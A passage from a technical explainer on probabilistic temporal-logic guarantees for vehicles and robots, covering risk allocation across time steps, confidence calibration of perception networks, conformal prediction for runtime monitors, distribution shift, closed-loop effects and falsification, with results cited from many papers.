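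Neither figure applies to this experiment, because the steps are far from independent. The only unknown is the other car's speed, and the formula uses a single random speed for all 20 steps. A statement such as "the other car is at least 0.4 ahead" is true whenever that speed is above some limit. With a tolerance of 20%, the limit at each step excludes at most the slowest 20% of possible speeds. The limits differ between steps, but the excluded ranges overlap, so together they exclude no more than the slowest 20%. Similarly, statements that hold only if the other car is slow enough exclude at most the fastest 20%.

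Any plan that satisfies the formula is therefore safe throughout with a probability of at least 60%. The probability is at least 80% if the plan relies only on the other car being fast enough, or only on it being slow enough. The 80% bound applies to a car that waits at the side and then turns in behind the other car, provided that waiting there is safe whatever the other car's speed.

These figures apply to one plan, under the formula's assumptions. They do not apply if the other driver brakes halfway through the two seconds, because a single speed then no longer describes the motion. They also do not directly measure safety over the whole run, because the controller replaces its plan at every step.

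### "Eventually" and "or" have the opposite problem

Suppose an event is certain to happen at exactly one of ten moments, each equally likely, so its probability is 10% at each moment. In PrSTL, "eventually, with probability above 95%" requires a single moment at which the probability exceeds 95%, so the formula is false even though the event is certain to happen.

An ordinary "or" has the same problem, as with the car that was almost certainly far enough to the left or to the right. If another car is certain to pass either ahead or behind, and the two are equally likely, each statement has a 50% chance of being true. Both therefore fail a 95% requirement, although one of them must be true. Dividing the tolerance between them makes this worse, because each statement then needs a probability above 95%.

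When the formula describes a goal, the error makes the controller too cautious. If one moment or one alternative reaches 95%, the whole "eventually" or "or" has a probability of at least 95%, so the controller's only mistake is to reject some plans that it could have accepted. But the same error can suppress an alarm when the formula describes a danger. A monitor that warns if "a pedestrian will eventually be in the lane" would stay silent in the ten-moment example.

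An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the predicate from "the event is happening now" to "the event has happened by now". The new predicate's probability rises from 10% at the first moment to 100% at the last, so "eventually" becomes true. However, calculating that probability requires knowing how the moments are related, which can't be determined from a separate probability for each moment.

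*Clairvoyant Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic* (Qin and Deshmukh, 2021) uses the joint distribution of all forecast values. The algorithm lists every combination of predicates that would make the formula true, then adds their probabilities and corrects for overlaps. Three overlapping combinations require seven terms, but twenty require more than a million, so the method suits short horizons. The published theorem also gives the distribution of the forecasts rather than of the future values. For pure noise, the best forecast is always the average, so the theorem would give a distribution with no spread. The algorithm would work equally well with the correct distribution.

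### What replanning does to the promise

A controller that replans at every step carries out only the first step of each plan. Suppose a car's plans each cover 20 steps and have a 95% probability of being safe over all of them. After 20 steps, the car has carried out the first steps of 20 different plans, each with its own 5% risk tolerance. The run is safe with a probability of about 95% if each plan's risk is spread evenly over its steps, but only 36% if all the risk is in the first step each time.

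Even this 36% assumes that a suitable plan always exists and that the car learns after each step whether it was safe. The pedestrian in the earlier example is certain to come too close at exactly one of 20 samples. After one safe sample, the probability at each remaining sample rises to 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which exceeds the tolerance, so the controller has to change its plan. If the car has only a camera and cannot tell whether the first sample was safe, the probability stays at 5% and nothing prompts a change. A learned sensor may therefore supply too little new information for replanning to help.

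Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, designed a controller to satisfy a formula over the whole run while replanning at every step. The end of the run is fixed, so each plan is one step shorter than the last. At every step, the controller requires the formula to hold over the whole run, including the part already observed. It divides the total tolerance among the replanning steps, then divides each share among the moments and parts of the formula. Farahani and colleagues prove that the run satisfies the formula with the required probability if every planning problem has a solution.

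If the run has already broken an "always" requirement, no plan can make the whole formula true, so the next problem has no solution. Assuming that every problem is solvable therefore rules out any violation before the last step. With normally distributed disturbances, nobody can guarantee solvability in advance. Farahani and colleagues estimated it by simulation instead, and every problem was solvable in all 200 of their runs.

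In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) point out that earlier controllers with a guarantee for the whole run could still reach a step at which no plan met the constraints. Their controller keeps all the regions it has predicted for the other agents and enforces the least restrictive one. New predictions can therefore relax the constraints but never tighten them, so a solvable problem remains solvable at later steps.

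Replanning at every step does not remove the need for a safety margin. In *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that replanned at every step but used plain STL, with no allowance for future disturbances. It satisfied the formula in 9% to 78% of runs across four simulated tasks. On the aircraft task, it succeeded in 9% of runs, compared with 35% when following a single plan.

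### The cost of constraining the whole formula

Farahani and colleagues tested their controller on heating a room over 12 hours, in 24 half-hour steps. The temperature had to stay above a reference value whenever the room was occupied, with a probability of at least 90%. None of the 200 simulated runs violated the temperature requirement. The controller is very cautious because it divides the tolerance twice. If the room were occupied throughout, the first plan would have a tolerance of 0.1/24, or 0.42%, and each moment in it would have a tolerance of 0.017%. The margin at each moment would be about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a single moment at 90%.

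It was still less cautious than planning for the worst case. The fans used 2.5 kWh on average, compared with 12.2 kWh for a controller that guarded against every disturbance within fixed limits. Each simulation took 19.4 s to compute, compared with 33.5 s for the worst-case controller and 3.9 s for a single plan with no replanning. Each plan took about 0.8 s, which is negligible for a room but would be too slow for a car that replans every 0.1 s.

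Newer methods avoid dividing the tolerance among the parts of the formula. Ma and colleagues calculate a tube around the planned path that the system stays inside for the whole run with a chosen probability. They then shrink every goal and enlarge every obstacle by the width of the tube, and search for a path that satisfies the altered formula under plain STL. As in pacSTL, the system then satisfies the whole formula with at least the tube's probability. A feedback controller keeps the tube narrow by steering the system back towards the path.

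On a simple linear system, they compared the width of this tube with the margins from Farahani and colleagues' divisions and from an older tube based on Boole's inequality. Both older margins grew with the number of time steps, and Farahani and colleagues' soon became so large that no plan was possible. The new tube covers continuous time, so its width does not depend on the number of steps. With a tolerance of 0.1%, all 10,000 simulated runs of each of the four tasks succeeded, and a four-legged robot completed a navigation task in all 50 trials. The guarantee requires a known limit on noise strength and a controller that can observe the state, which a learned sensor may not provide.

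*Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also bounds the error over a whole run at once, but obtains the bound from data. It then tightens the formula's robustness to allow for that error, which works because the rules of STL do not enlarge errors. Bounding the largest error in each run accounts for how errors at different moments are related. In the table above, such a bound would ideally give the margins in the last column, so the car would need a margin of only 1.64 standard deviations when one error affects all samples.

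Besset and colleagues call the probability constraint on the whole formula "not directly tractable" and replace it with linear constraints at the time intervals that determine whether the formula is satisfied. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) constrain the safety of the whole trajectory directly. They use dynamic programming, which computes the best action for every state. For most systems this requires dividing the states into a grid, and the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables.

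Schmid and colleagues also found that, even under a correct constraint on the whole run, a controller may cause failures as often as the constraint allows if they lower the average it minimizes, such as battery use per run. A crashed drone, for example, uses no more battery. They avoid this by minimizing the average over safe runs only.

### The case for promises about single moments

Supporters of predicate-level methods can reply that a guarantee about each moment is useful in itself. Because each guarantee covers one predicate at one moment, an engineer can see which predicate failed and when. Such guarantees are also quick to enforce. For linear predicates, the method of Safaoui and colleagues needs only the mean and covariance of the state at each time, and it leaves the STL operators unchanged. It doesn't need the joint distribution over all moments, which few learned sensors supply.

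The reply is strongest for requirements with no fixed end, which Safaoui and colleagues' method can handle. If a system faces new, unbounded noise at every step, and the risk of failure at each step never drops below some fixed level, the probability of never failing falls to zero as the run gets longer. No controller can then guarantee a 95% chance of safety over the whole run, but a controller can still guarantee 95%, or 99.99%, at each moment.

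*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) argues that planners should check the collision bound at each configuration along the path, because adding or multiplying the probabilities is too conservative. That criticism is fair, but a path that passes the check at every point may still have a high probability of a collision somewhere along it.

An engineer can use guarantees about single moments to find a plan quickly, then measure the risk of the whole run separately. Janson and colleagues do something similar. Their planner enlarges the obstacles, finds a path, simulates many complete runs along it, and adjusts the enlargement until the collision rate reaches the target. To save time, it simulates collisions more often than they would really occur and corrects for this in the estimate. In their 2015 tests, planning and simulation together took roughly 5 to 10 seconds on one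 processor. They note that overestimating the risk may do little harm when errors are normally distributed, since a small extra distance from obstacles reduces the risk a great deal. The exception is when the larger margin closes a narrow gap, leaving the robot with a much longer route or none at all.

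## Whether the stated probability can be trusted

A margin of 1.64 standard deviations makes one sample 95% safe only if the stated standard deviation is correct. If a network outputs a standard deviation of 1 m when the real one is 1.5 m, the margin of 1.64 m is only 1.1 real standard deviations, and the probability of failure is about 14% instead of 5%. With a stricter margin, the probability of failure grows by a larger factor. The margin of 2.81 m that protects all 20 samples is 1.87 real standard deviations, so each sample fails with a probability of about 3%, twelve times the intended 0.25%.

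Every repair needs a distribution, a set of possible signals or a bound on the error as input. An engineer can take this input from the network's own confidence or from a record of its past errors.

### What a network's confidence is worth

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be real objects. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues tested this in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. They grouped detections by score and compared the average score in each group with the share of detections that were correct. The average gap was 8.6 percentage points for a detector that used cameras and 15.5 points for one that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

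Engineers can adjust the scores after training, using labelled data. The best standard adjustment, fitted separately for each class, reduced the gaps to 3.0 and 1.9 points. Some networks need less correction. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) cites a driving model whose gap was only 4.3 points before adjustment and 3.8 after.

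Even a calibrated score gives little information about whether "always d ≥ 10" holds. Beemelmanns and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 2 m of the real object's centre, so a pedestrian at 9 m whom the detector places at 10.5 m counts as correctly detected. Their detectors also gave a standard deviation for the position of each object they found, but they gave none for a pedestrian they missed, and the test of those figures included only detected objects.

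They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off connections in the network and which STL-U uses for its bands. They compared each stated probability, from 0 to 100%, with the share of true positions inside the corresponding interval. For the camera detector, the average gap was 36 percentage points with dropout and 4 with a network trained to output its own variance. The worst possible average gap is 50. Part of the problem with dropout was that combining the network's repeated outputs merged objects standing close together. That would not happen in a forecast of a single quantity such as blood glucose, but the result is still a reason to test dropout bands before using them.

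Forecasts of where pedestrians will walk have a similar problem. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested networks that watch pedestrians for 3.2 s and predict a normal distribution for each position over the next 4.8 s. The table shows how often the true position was inside the regions that one of these networks, Social-LSTM, predicted. ETH is one of four recorded scenes.

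| Stated probability | True share, ETH | True share, average of four scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 43% | 54% |
| 86% | 67% | 78% |
| 99% | 82% | 89% |

The regions for low probabilities were too large, and those for high probabilities were too small. A planner that relied on the 99% region would be using a 1% probability that the pedestrian was outside it, but on average the pedestrian was outside it 11% of the time.

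Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the position where the pedestrian went. One part of the objective favours small regions and another favours large ones, and they argue that training can fail to balance the two. There are probably other causes too, because the correct variance would give the best score if errors were normally distributed and training data were unlimited. A normal distribution fitted to errors that are usually small but occasionally very large would produce the pattern in the table. The researchers also note that the networks overfitted the small ETH dataset, so errors in training were smaller than errors on new data.

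Their new objective compares the whole distribution of errors with the one a normal distribution implies. For Social-LSTM, it reduced the average gap over 100 confidence levels from 12 points to 7, which is still more than the 5% tolerance of a typical safety requirement.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a bound on the errors without relying on the network's confidence. The "split" version keeps the data for training the network separate from the data for measuring its errors. For the car, it works as follows:

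1. The engineer sets aside 99 runs that played no part in training and for which the true distances are available.
2. Each run gets one error score. Here it is the largest amount by which an estimate exceeds the true distance at any of the 20 samples.
3. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest, C. With K runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
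4. In a new run, the monitor subtracts C from every estimate.

With a probability of at least 95%, none of the 20 lowered estimates is above the true distance. If C is 0.8 m and "always d ≥ 10" has a robustness of 1 m on the original estimates, the lower bound on its true robustness is 0.2 m.

This holds if the new run and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally probable. When the scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the new run's score is then equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. It exceeds C only if it is in one of the last five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how errors at different samples are related, because each run contributes a single score. It also holds for a bad network, although C is then large.

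Runs drawn independently from the same conditions are exchangeable, but runs recorded in summer are not exchangeable with a run in winter. An engineer also cannot replace 99 runs with 99 images from one drive, because those images have the same street, glare and camera angle.

The required number of runs grows quickly with the promised probability. A probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 runs. With only 998, the bound would have to be the 999th smallest score, which does not exist, so it would be infinite. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) state the general condition in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*. With exactly 999 runs, the bound is the largest score. If the tracker follows the wrong pedestrian in 0.2% of runs, there is an 86% chance that the 999 runs include at least one such run, in which case the bound is many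 metres.

Conformal prediction needs large datasets and does not improve the network's predictions, so Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues prefer to train the network for calibration. But training alone gives no guarantee about new data. Conformal prediction works just as well on a network trained their way, and that network's smaller errors would lead to a smaller bound.

### What the guarantee averages over

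The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and over situations on the road, but a real car relies on one set of runs and faces one situation at a time.

An engineer normally calibrates once and uses the same C in every car. The 99 runs may have been easy ones by chance. If many engineers each collected their own 99 runs, their bounds would cover 95% of new runs on average, but about 44% of the bounds would cover less than 95%, and about 2.5% would cover less than 90%. More runs reduce this variation. With 5,680 runs, almost every bound would cover between 94% and 96%.

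An engineer who wants confidence in the particular set can use a higher rank. This takes more runs, for the same reason that the bound on value-at-risk required 4,603. The next table gives the minimum number of runs for each type of guarantee.

| Share of new runs covered | On average over calibration sets | With 99% confidence for the set at hand |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 |
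| 99.9% | 999 | 4,603 |

The guarantee in pacSTL, with one probability inside another, is of the type in the last column.

Averaging over situations is a harder problem to fix. Suppose 90% of runs take place in daylight and 10% at night, and the bound fails in 1% of daylight runs and 41% of night runs. The overall failure rate is the stated 5%, but at night the bound holds only 59% of the time. The engineer can calibrate day and night separately with enough runs of each. The same could be done for rain, glare or crowded streets, but no finite dataset has enough runs for every combination.

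A less demanding method is to divide each error by its predicted size, which makes the bound wider in glare and narrower in clear daylight. This usually spreads the failures more evenly across conditions. However, the formal guarantee still holds only on average, and a network that doesn't detect glare will not widen its bound.

### From predicted paths to a verdict on a formula

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods for applying conformal prediction to a monitor that observes part of a run and predicts the rest with a neural network.

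The direct method calibrates the robustness of the whole formula. For each held-out run, the score is the robustness of the predicted path minus the robustness of the real one, so a positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. The monitor takes C from the sorted scores as before. If the predicted robustness in a new run is greater than C, the monitor reports that the formula holds.

The indirect method calibrates the predicted states. It finds a separate radius for each future time, draws a ball of that radius around the predicted state, and takes the lowest value of each predicate within the ball. The ordinary rules of STL then combine these worst cases, provided the formula contains no "not". Unlike the direct method, this shows an engineer which predicate might fail and when. For all the balls to contain the true states at once, the method divides the tolerance δ by the number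 of future times.

This division requires many calibration runs. In a test on a simulated F-16, the aircraft had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps with 95% probability. Each step had a tolerance of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues had 5,680. In a second test, on two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, they had 200, so they could use only the direct method.

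The direct bound held in 96 of 100 test flights and in 95 of 100 drives with each controller, close to the intended 95%. The monitor passed no flight that violated the requirement. For the rule that the car stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre, it wrongly passed one drive out of 100 with one controller and none with the other.

Later versions of the indirect method avoid the division. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, compute the ratio of the error at each time to the largest error at that time in a separate set of runs, and use the largest ratio as the run's only score. If the largest errors in the separate set were 0.2 m after half a second and 1 m after two seconds, errors of 0.3 m and 1.5 m at those times both give a ratio of 1.5. The 95% guarantee then needs only 19 calibration runs, however many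 time steps the formula covers. Yu and colleagues use the same idea for several pedestrians or vehicles at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) instead sets a separate region for each future time, which again raises the question of how to combine safety at single moments into safety over the whole run.

The direct method's guarantee limits the share of all runs that the monitor passes but that turn out to violate the formula, not the share of passed runs that do. If the monitor passes only 10% of runs, half of those could be violations without breaking a 5% guarantee. If only 4% of runs violate the formula, a monitor that passes every run also meets that guarantee. To be informative, δ must be well below the rate of violations, which for a safe car requires a very large number of calibration runs.

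### A monitor that works from images

Both methods of Lindemann and colleagues assume that the monitor has access to the true state up to the present, which a car with a camera does not have. In May 2026, Hoxha and colleagues introduced monitors that receive only images and produce a lower bound on the robustness of a formula about the recent past, such as "the road ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps". If the bound is positive, the monitor certifies the requirement as satisfied. Otherwise it reports the result as uncertain.

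They tested two designs with the same image network. Both use seven predicates, such as clearance from pedestrians and clearance in front.

- The rolling monitor estimates the seven current values at each step and stores them. To evaluate a formula, it lowers each stored estimate by the calibrated radius and then applies the minimums and maximums of STL.
- The semantic-basis monitor estimates the minimums and maximums themselves. For each predicate it outputs the lowest and the highest value over five windows, from 1 to 16 steps back, which makes 70 numbers. It combines these into the formula and then subtracts the radius.

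One calibration covers every formula without "not", because lowering the inputs of such a formula never raises its robustness. If every lowered estimate is at or below its true value, the robustness computed from those estimates is at or below the true robustness for all these formulas. The score for a calibration run is the largest scaled overestimate among all the outputs, and the tolerance does not have to be divided among formulas. An engineer can also compute a smaller radius for one formula, using the recorded errors for only the outputs it depends on, but the guarantee then applies to that formula alone.

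The semantic-basis monitor supports every "and"/"or" combination of its 70 numbers. Hoxha and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no representation containing less information could do so. Each number is itself the robustness of a formula in the family, so any adequate representation must determine all 70. The rolling monitor stores 119 numbers, seven for each of 17 steps, but it also supports formulas with nested time operators.

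It matters whether calibration comes before or after taking the minimum, because most errors do not affect the minimum. Suppose the true distances at three samples are 14, 12 and 10.5 m, and the estimates are 15.5, 12 and 10.6 m. Calibrating before the minimum gives this run a score of 1.5 m, the error at the first sample. Calibrating afterwards gives a score of only 0.1 m, because the minimum of the estimates is 0.1 m too high. Longer windows contain more errors that do not affect the minimum, so calibrating first tends to inflate the score more.

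The first benchmark is a simulated crossing, where a robot drives towards a goal while three pedestrians approach. The monitor receives small overhead images, some degraded by fog, noise or compression. Hoxha and colleagues used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. The second benchmark uses 8.8-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. The table shows the radius (smaller is better) for the requirement that the front has been clear throughout a window.

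| Benchmark and window | Rolling, random moment | Semantic basis, random moment | Rolling, whole run | Semantic basis, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 1 step | 0.21 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 5.78 |
| Crossing, 4 steps | 0.38 | 0.39 | 6.67 | 5.82 |
| Crossing, 16 steps | 2.25 | 0.56 | 6.67 | 5.61 |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.91 | 0.81 | 4.27 | 5.96 |
| Waymo, 4 steps | 1.64 | 0.82 | 4.27 | 6.36 |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 2.94 | 1.91 | 4.27 | 8.78 |

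At the crossing, the rolling monitor has the smaller radius for the shortest window, because seven current values are easier to learn than 70 minimums and maximums. For the longest window, the semantic-basis monitor, which is calibrated after the minimum is taken, has a radius a quarter the size of the rolling monitor's. It certified 87% of time steps for that window, compared with 60% for the rolling monitor. The requirement was true at nearly every step, and only about 0.3% of the semantic-basis monitor's certificates and 0.1% of the rolling monitor's were wrong.

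The fourfold advantage applies to a bound that holds with 90% probability at one randomly chosen moment. Such a bound may well fail at some point during a whole run. When Hoxha and colleagues required it to hold at every moment of the run, both monitors' radii at the crossing rose to around 6, and for the longest window both certified only about 36% of time steps. Under this requirement, the rolling monitor's radius no longer depends on the window, because it already has to cover every estimate in the run. As a result, the rolling monitor did better than the semantic-basis monitor on the Waymo data. The paper reports the same reversal at the crossing, but its table shows the semantic-basis monitor still slightly ahead there.

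The Waymo results also show that a 90% guarantee can offer little protection at dangerous moments. One requirement was true at 96% of time steps. At the remaining 4%, the semantic-basis monitor wrongly certified it 32% of the time, and the rolling monitor did so 10% of the time. Both monitors stayed well within the guarantee, which would have allowed a false certificate at every unsafe step. On another requirement, a more cautious monitor built for comparison issued certificates at only 0.1% of time steps, and 24% of those certificates were wrong.

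Hoxha and colleagues drew bird's-eye views from the recorded positions of real vehicles instead of using camera footage, so every recorded vehicle was visible in the right place. The experiment shows that the calibration works when a network must recover distances from pixels, but not how large the radius would be for a camera behind a windscreen, with pedestrians hidden by parked cars.

### Forecasts with several distinct futures

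A single robustness interval is of little use when the future could go two very different ways. For example, if a pedestrian might either wait (robustness between 2 and 3 m) or cross (robustness between −4 and −3 m), an interval that covers both outcomes runs from −4 to 3 m.

The problem is worse when crossing is rare. If the pedestrian crosses in 4% of runs, the interval from 2 to 3 m is wrong in all of those runs but still satisfies a 95% guarantee, as long as it is nearly always right when the pedestrian waits.

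Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, calculate a separate interval for each type of future, or mode. Their method, GenQPM, has four steps:

1. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, generates many possible paths from the current state.
2. A classifier sorts the paths into modes, such as turning left, turning right and going straight.
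3. For each mode, the monitor computes the robustness of the paths and takes a low and a high quantile as a provisional interval.
4. Conformal prediction corrects each interval, using only calibration runs of the same mode. The score is how far the true robustness lies outside the provisional interval, and it is negative when the value lies inside, so the correction can also narrow an interval.

The guarantee now holds within each mode, so good predictions for easy futures can no longer offset bad predictions for rare ones. In four case studies, including navigation and a road crossing, the separate intervals were much narrower than a single interval for all modes.

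Each mode needs its own calibration runs, which a person or a program must label. A 99.9% guarantee for the crossing pedestrian takes at least 999 runs in which the pedestrian crosses, or about 25,000 runs in all if the pedestrian crosses in 4% of them. The intervals also don't show how probable each mode is. A monitor that needs this probability must still take it from the network or estimate it by counting how often each mode occurred in similar situations.

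### When conditions change

Recalibrated confidence becomes less reliable when the new data differ from the old. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their detectors on images and lidar data with ten kinds of simulated corruption. After the best standard adjustments, the average gap was still about 7 points for both detectors, compared with 3.0 and 1.9 points on ordinary data. Their own adjustment, which accounts for how unfamiliar each object is to the network, did only slightly better, with gaps of 7.2 and 6.8 points.

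Pedestrian forecasts showed the same weakness. For one network, Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found an average gap of 11 points on scenes like those in training and 20 points on a scene left out of training. With their own training objective, the gap was smaller but still rose from 6 points to 15.

Conformal prediction doesn't protect against such changes either, because the new run is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Zhao and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming a limit ε on the size of the shift. One measure they use is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. If ε is 0.03, an error with a 2% probability in the calibration conditions has a probability of at most 5% in the new ones. To keep a 5% tolerance, the engineer calibrates for 2%. In general, the rank rises from (K + 1)(1 − δ) to (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε),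 rounded up.

How much the bound widens depends on the largest errors. The next table is for a 95% guarantee with 999 calibration runs. The last column gives the approximate margin if the scores are normally distributed with mean zero.

| Largest permitted shift ε | Rank among 999 scores | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 960 | 1.75 |
| 0.03 | 980 | 2.05 |
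| 0.04 | 990 | 2.33 |
| 0.049 | 999 | 3.09 |
| 0.05 or more | none | infinite |

Once ε reaches δ, no amount of data gives a finite bound. An arbitrarily large error could then occur with a probability of 5% under the new conditions without ever having appeared in the calibration runs. For a 99.9% guarantee, a shift of 0.001 is enough to reach this limit.

Real shifts can easily exceed these limits. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a simulated robot arm picks up a box whose starting position varies over 20 cm in each of two directions. When they moved both ranges by 1 cm, the estimated shift in the errors was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one. A finite bound still existed because they were aiming for 80% coverage, but a 95% guarantee would have been impossible.

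In a second experiment, on an F-16's altitude, they increased the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet and estimated a shift of 0.142. The direct method reached the intended 80% only with the correction. The indirect methods were conservative enough to reach 80% either way.

The estimated shift of 0.142 is for the error scores. The theorem's assumption is about complete altitude records, for which the shift is roughly 0.7, because small differences in noise at each of more than 100 samples add up. A shift that large would leave no useful bound. Using the smaller figure is legitimate because only the scores enter the calculation, but estimating it requires measuring scores in the new conditions.

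Zhao and colleagues did this with 800 to 1,000 runs from the new conditions for each estimate. They used it to check the theory, and they suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to groups of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and they also acknowledge that ε is often not known in advance. An engineer with 800 labelled runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them and would not need ε.

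The method is more useful for finding how large a shift can be before a verdict loses its guarantee. If the predicted robustness exceeds the largest of the 999 scores, the 95% guarantee holds for any shift up to 0.049. If it exceeds only the 960th smallest, the guarantee holds up to 0.01. The shift caused by the first snow of winter could be 0.01 or 0.5, depending on the road and the camera, and measuring it requires runs in snow with the true distances recorded.

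## What changes when a controller acts on the predictions

A car's own controller can change the car's conditions, just as snow can. The distance estimate determines how hard the car brakes, and the braking determines where the car is a moment later. The camera's view from there determines the next error. Errors measured with one controller may therefore differ from those with another, even on the same road in the same weather.

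### An estimator that fails only at close range

Suppose an engineer collects 99 calibration runs from cautious drivers who never come within 15 m of a pedestrian. At those distances the network's estimates are at most 0.5 m too high, so conformal prediction gives a bound C of 0.5 m. The network had few training images from closer than 15 m, and in that range it overestimates the distance by half the difference between 15 m and the true distance.

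| True distance | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 14 m | 14.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 12 m | 13.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 10 m | 12.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 6 m | 10.5 m | 4.5 m |

A new controller uses the bound to drive towards a waiting pedestrian. It stops the car when the estimated distance falls to 10.5 m, which should leave at least 10 m. If we ignore braking distance, the car stops 6 m away. The bound fails because the controller took the car to distances that none of the other 99 runs contain, so the new run is not exchangeable with them. The engineer's calculation was correct, and the road and the pedestrian had not changed. The estimated closing speed is also too low, because the distance estimate falls by only half a metre for each metre the car moves forward. A controller that brakes according to time to collision therefore brakes late.

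Recalibrating with the new controller doesn't solve the problem. The new runs contain errors of up to 4.5 m, so C rises to 4.5 m and the car stops at an estimate of 14.5 m, which is a true distance of 14 m. Runs with this more cautious controller contain errors of only 0.5 m. If the engineer calibrates on those, C falls back to 0.5 m and the car again stops at 6 m. The value C = 2.5 m is consistent, because the car then stops at an estimate of 12.5 m and a true distance of 10 m, where the error is exactly 2.5 m. To find this value, the engineer has to record how the error depends on distance instead of keeping one number per run.

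The same pattern appears in TaxiNet, a real network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted the network's position estimates for 11,108 images into five classes.

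| True position | Images | Correct class | Classed as "centre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| near left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| near right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The researchers suggest that the network does best on the centre line because most of its training images came from there. A controller that keeps the aircraft in the middle gets good estimates, which help it keep the aircraft there. Once the aircraft has drifted to the far left, the network is more likely to place it in the centre than at its true position.

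### People who react to the car

Forecasts of other people have a further problem, because people can see the car and may react to it. Yu and colleagues designed a controller for a robot or car that moves among agents it cannot control. At every step, it looks for a new plan that satisfies the STL formula for every path the agents could take within the regions that conformal prediction places around their forecasts. Like Stamouli and colleagues' controller, it can relax its constraints as new forecasts arrive but never tightens them.

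Yu and colleagues prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every later one has a solution too and the run satisfies the formula. The guarantee covers a whole run with replanning, but it assumes that the agents' paths come from a distribution that does not depend on the controller. Yu and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that cautious driving changes pedestrians' behaviour very little. The assumption is plausible in one of their case studies, where the controller heats a hall and people in two neighbouring meeting rooms set their own temperatures.

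In traffic, a controller's actions can change what pedestrians do. Suppose the calibration runs come from cars that kept their speed, and the pedestrian stepped out in 2% of them. Regions that hold in 95% of runs can then leave out the paths on which the pedestrian steps out. Now suppose the new controller slows down whenever it detects someone at the kerb, and 20% of pedestrians respond by stepping out. The regions can then fail in 20% of runs, even though the controller is more cautious than the drivers in the calibration data.

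Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption. Robust conformal prediction can allow for a limited shift, but the 18-percentage-point change in this example is far too large for a 95% guarantee. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the regions after each miss and shrinks them after each success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if people react to the car. But this does not protect the pedestrian in any particular encounter, and the car must observe people's true paths to know when a forecast missed.

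A simulator can include the reactions directly. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) describes one in which other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a driver's acceleration from the vehicle's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. These vehicles respond to the car under test, so the simulation doesn't need to assume that their paths are independent of it. The result depends on how closely real drivers follow the formula, which covers car-following but not a pedestrian's decision to cross.

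### Searching for a scene that breaks the requirement

Once engineers can simulate the whole loop, they can search for a run that violates the STL formula, a process called falsification. The simulator provides the true distance, so the search can use ordinary robustness and try more scenes like those with the smallest margins. Robustness has kinks wherever the minimum moves from one sample to another, so many tools use derivative-free search methods.

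The difficulty with a camera is the number of possible inputs. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, considered an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car at least a set distance from an obstacle. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so trying all images is out of the question. They reduce the search in four steps:

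1. They replace the image classifier with a perfect one and find the starting speeds and distances at which the car is safe.
2. They replace it with one that is always wrong and find the smaller set of conditions that are still safe.
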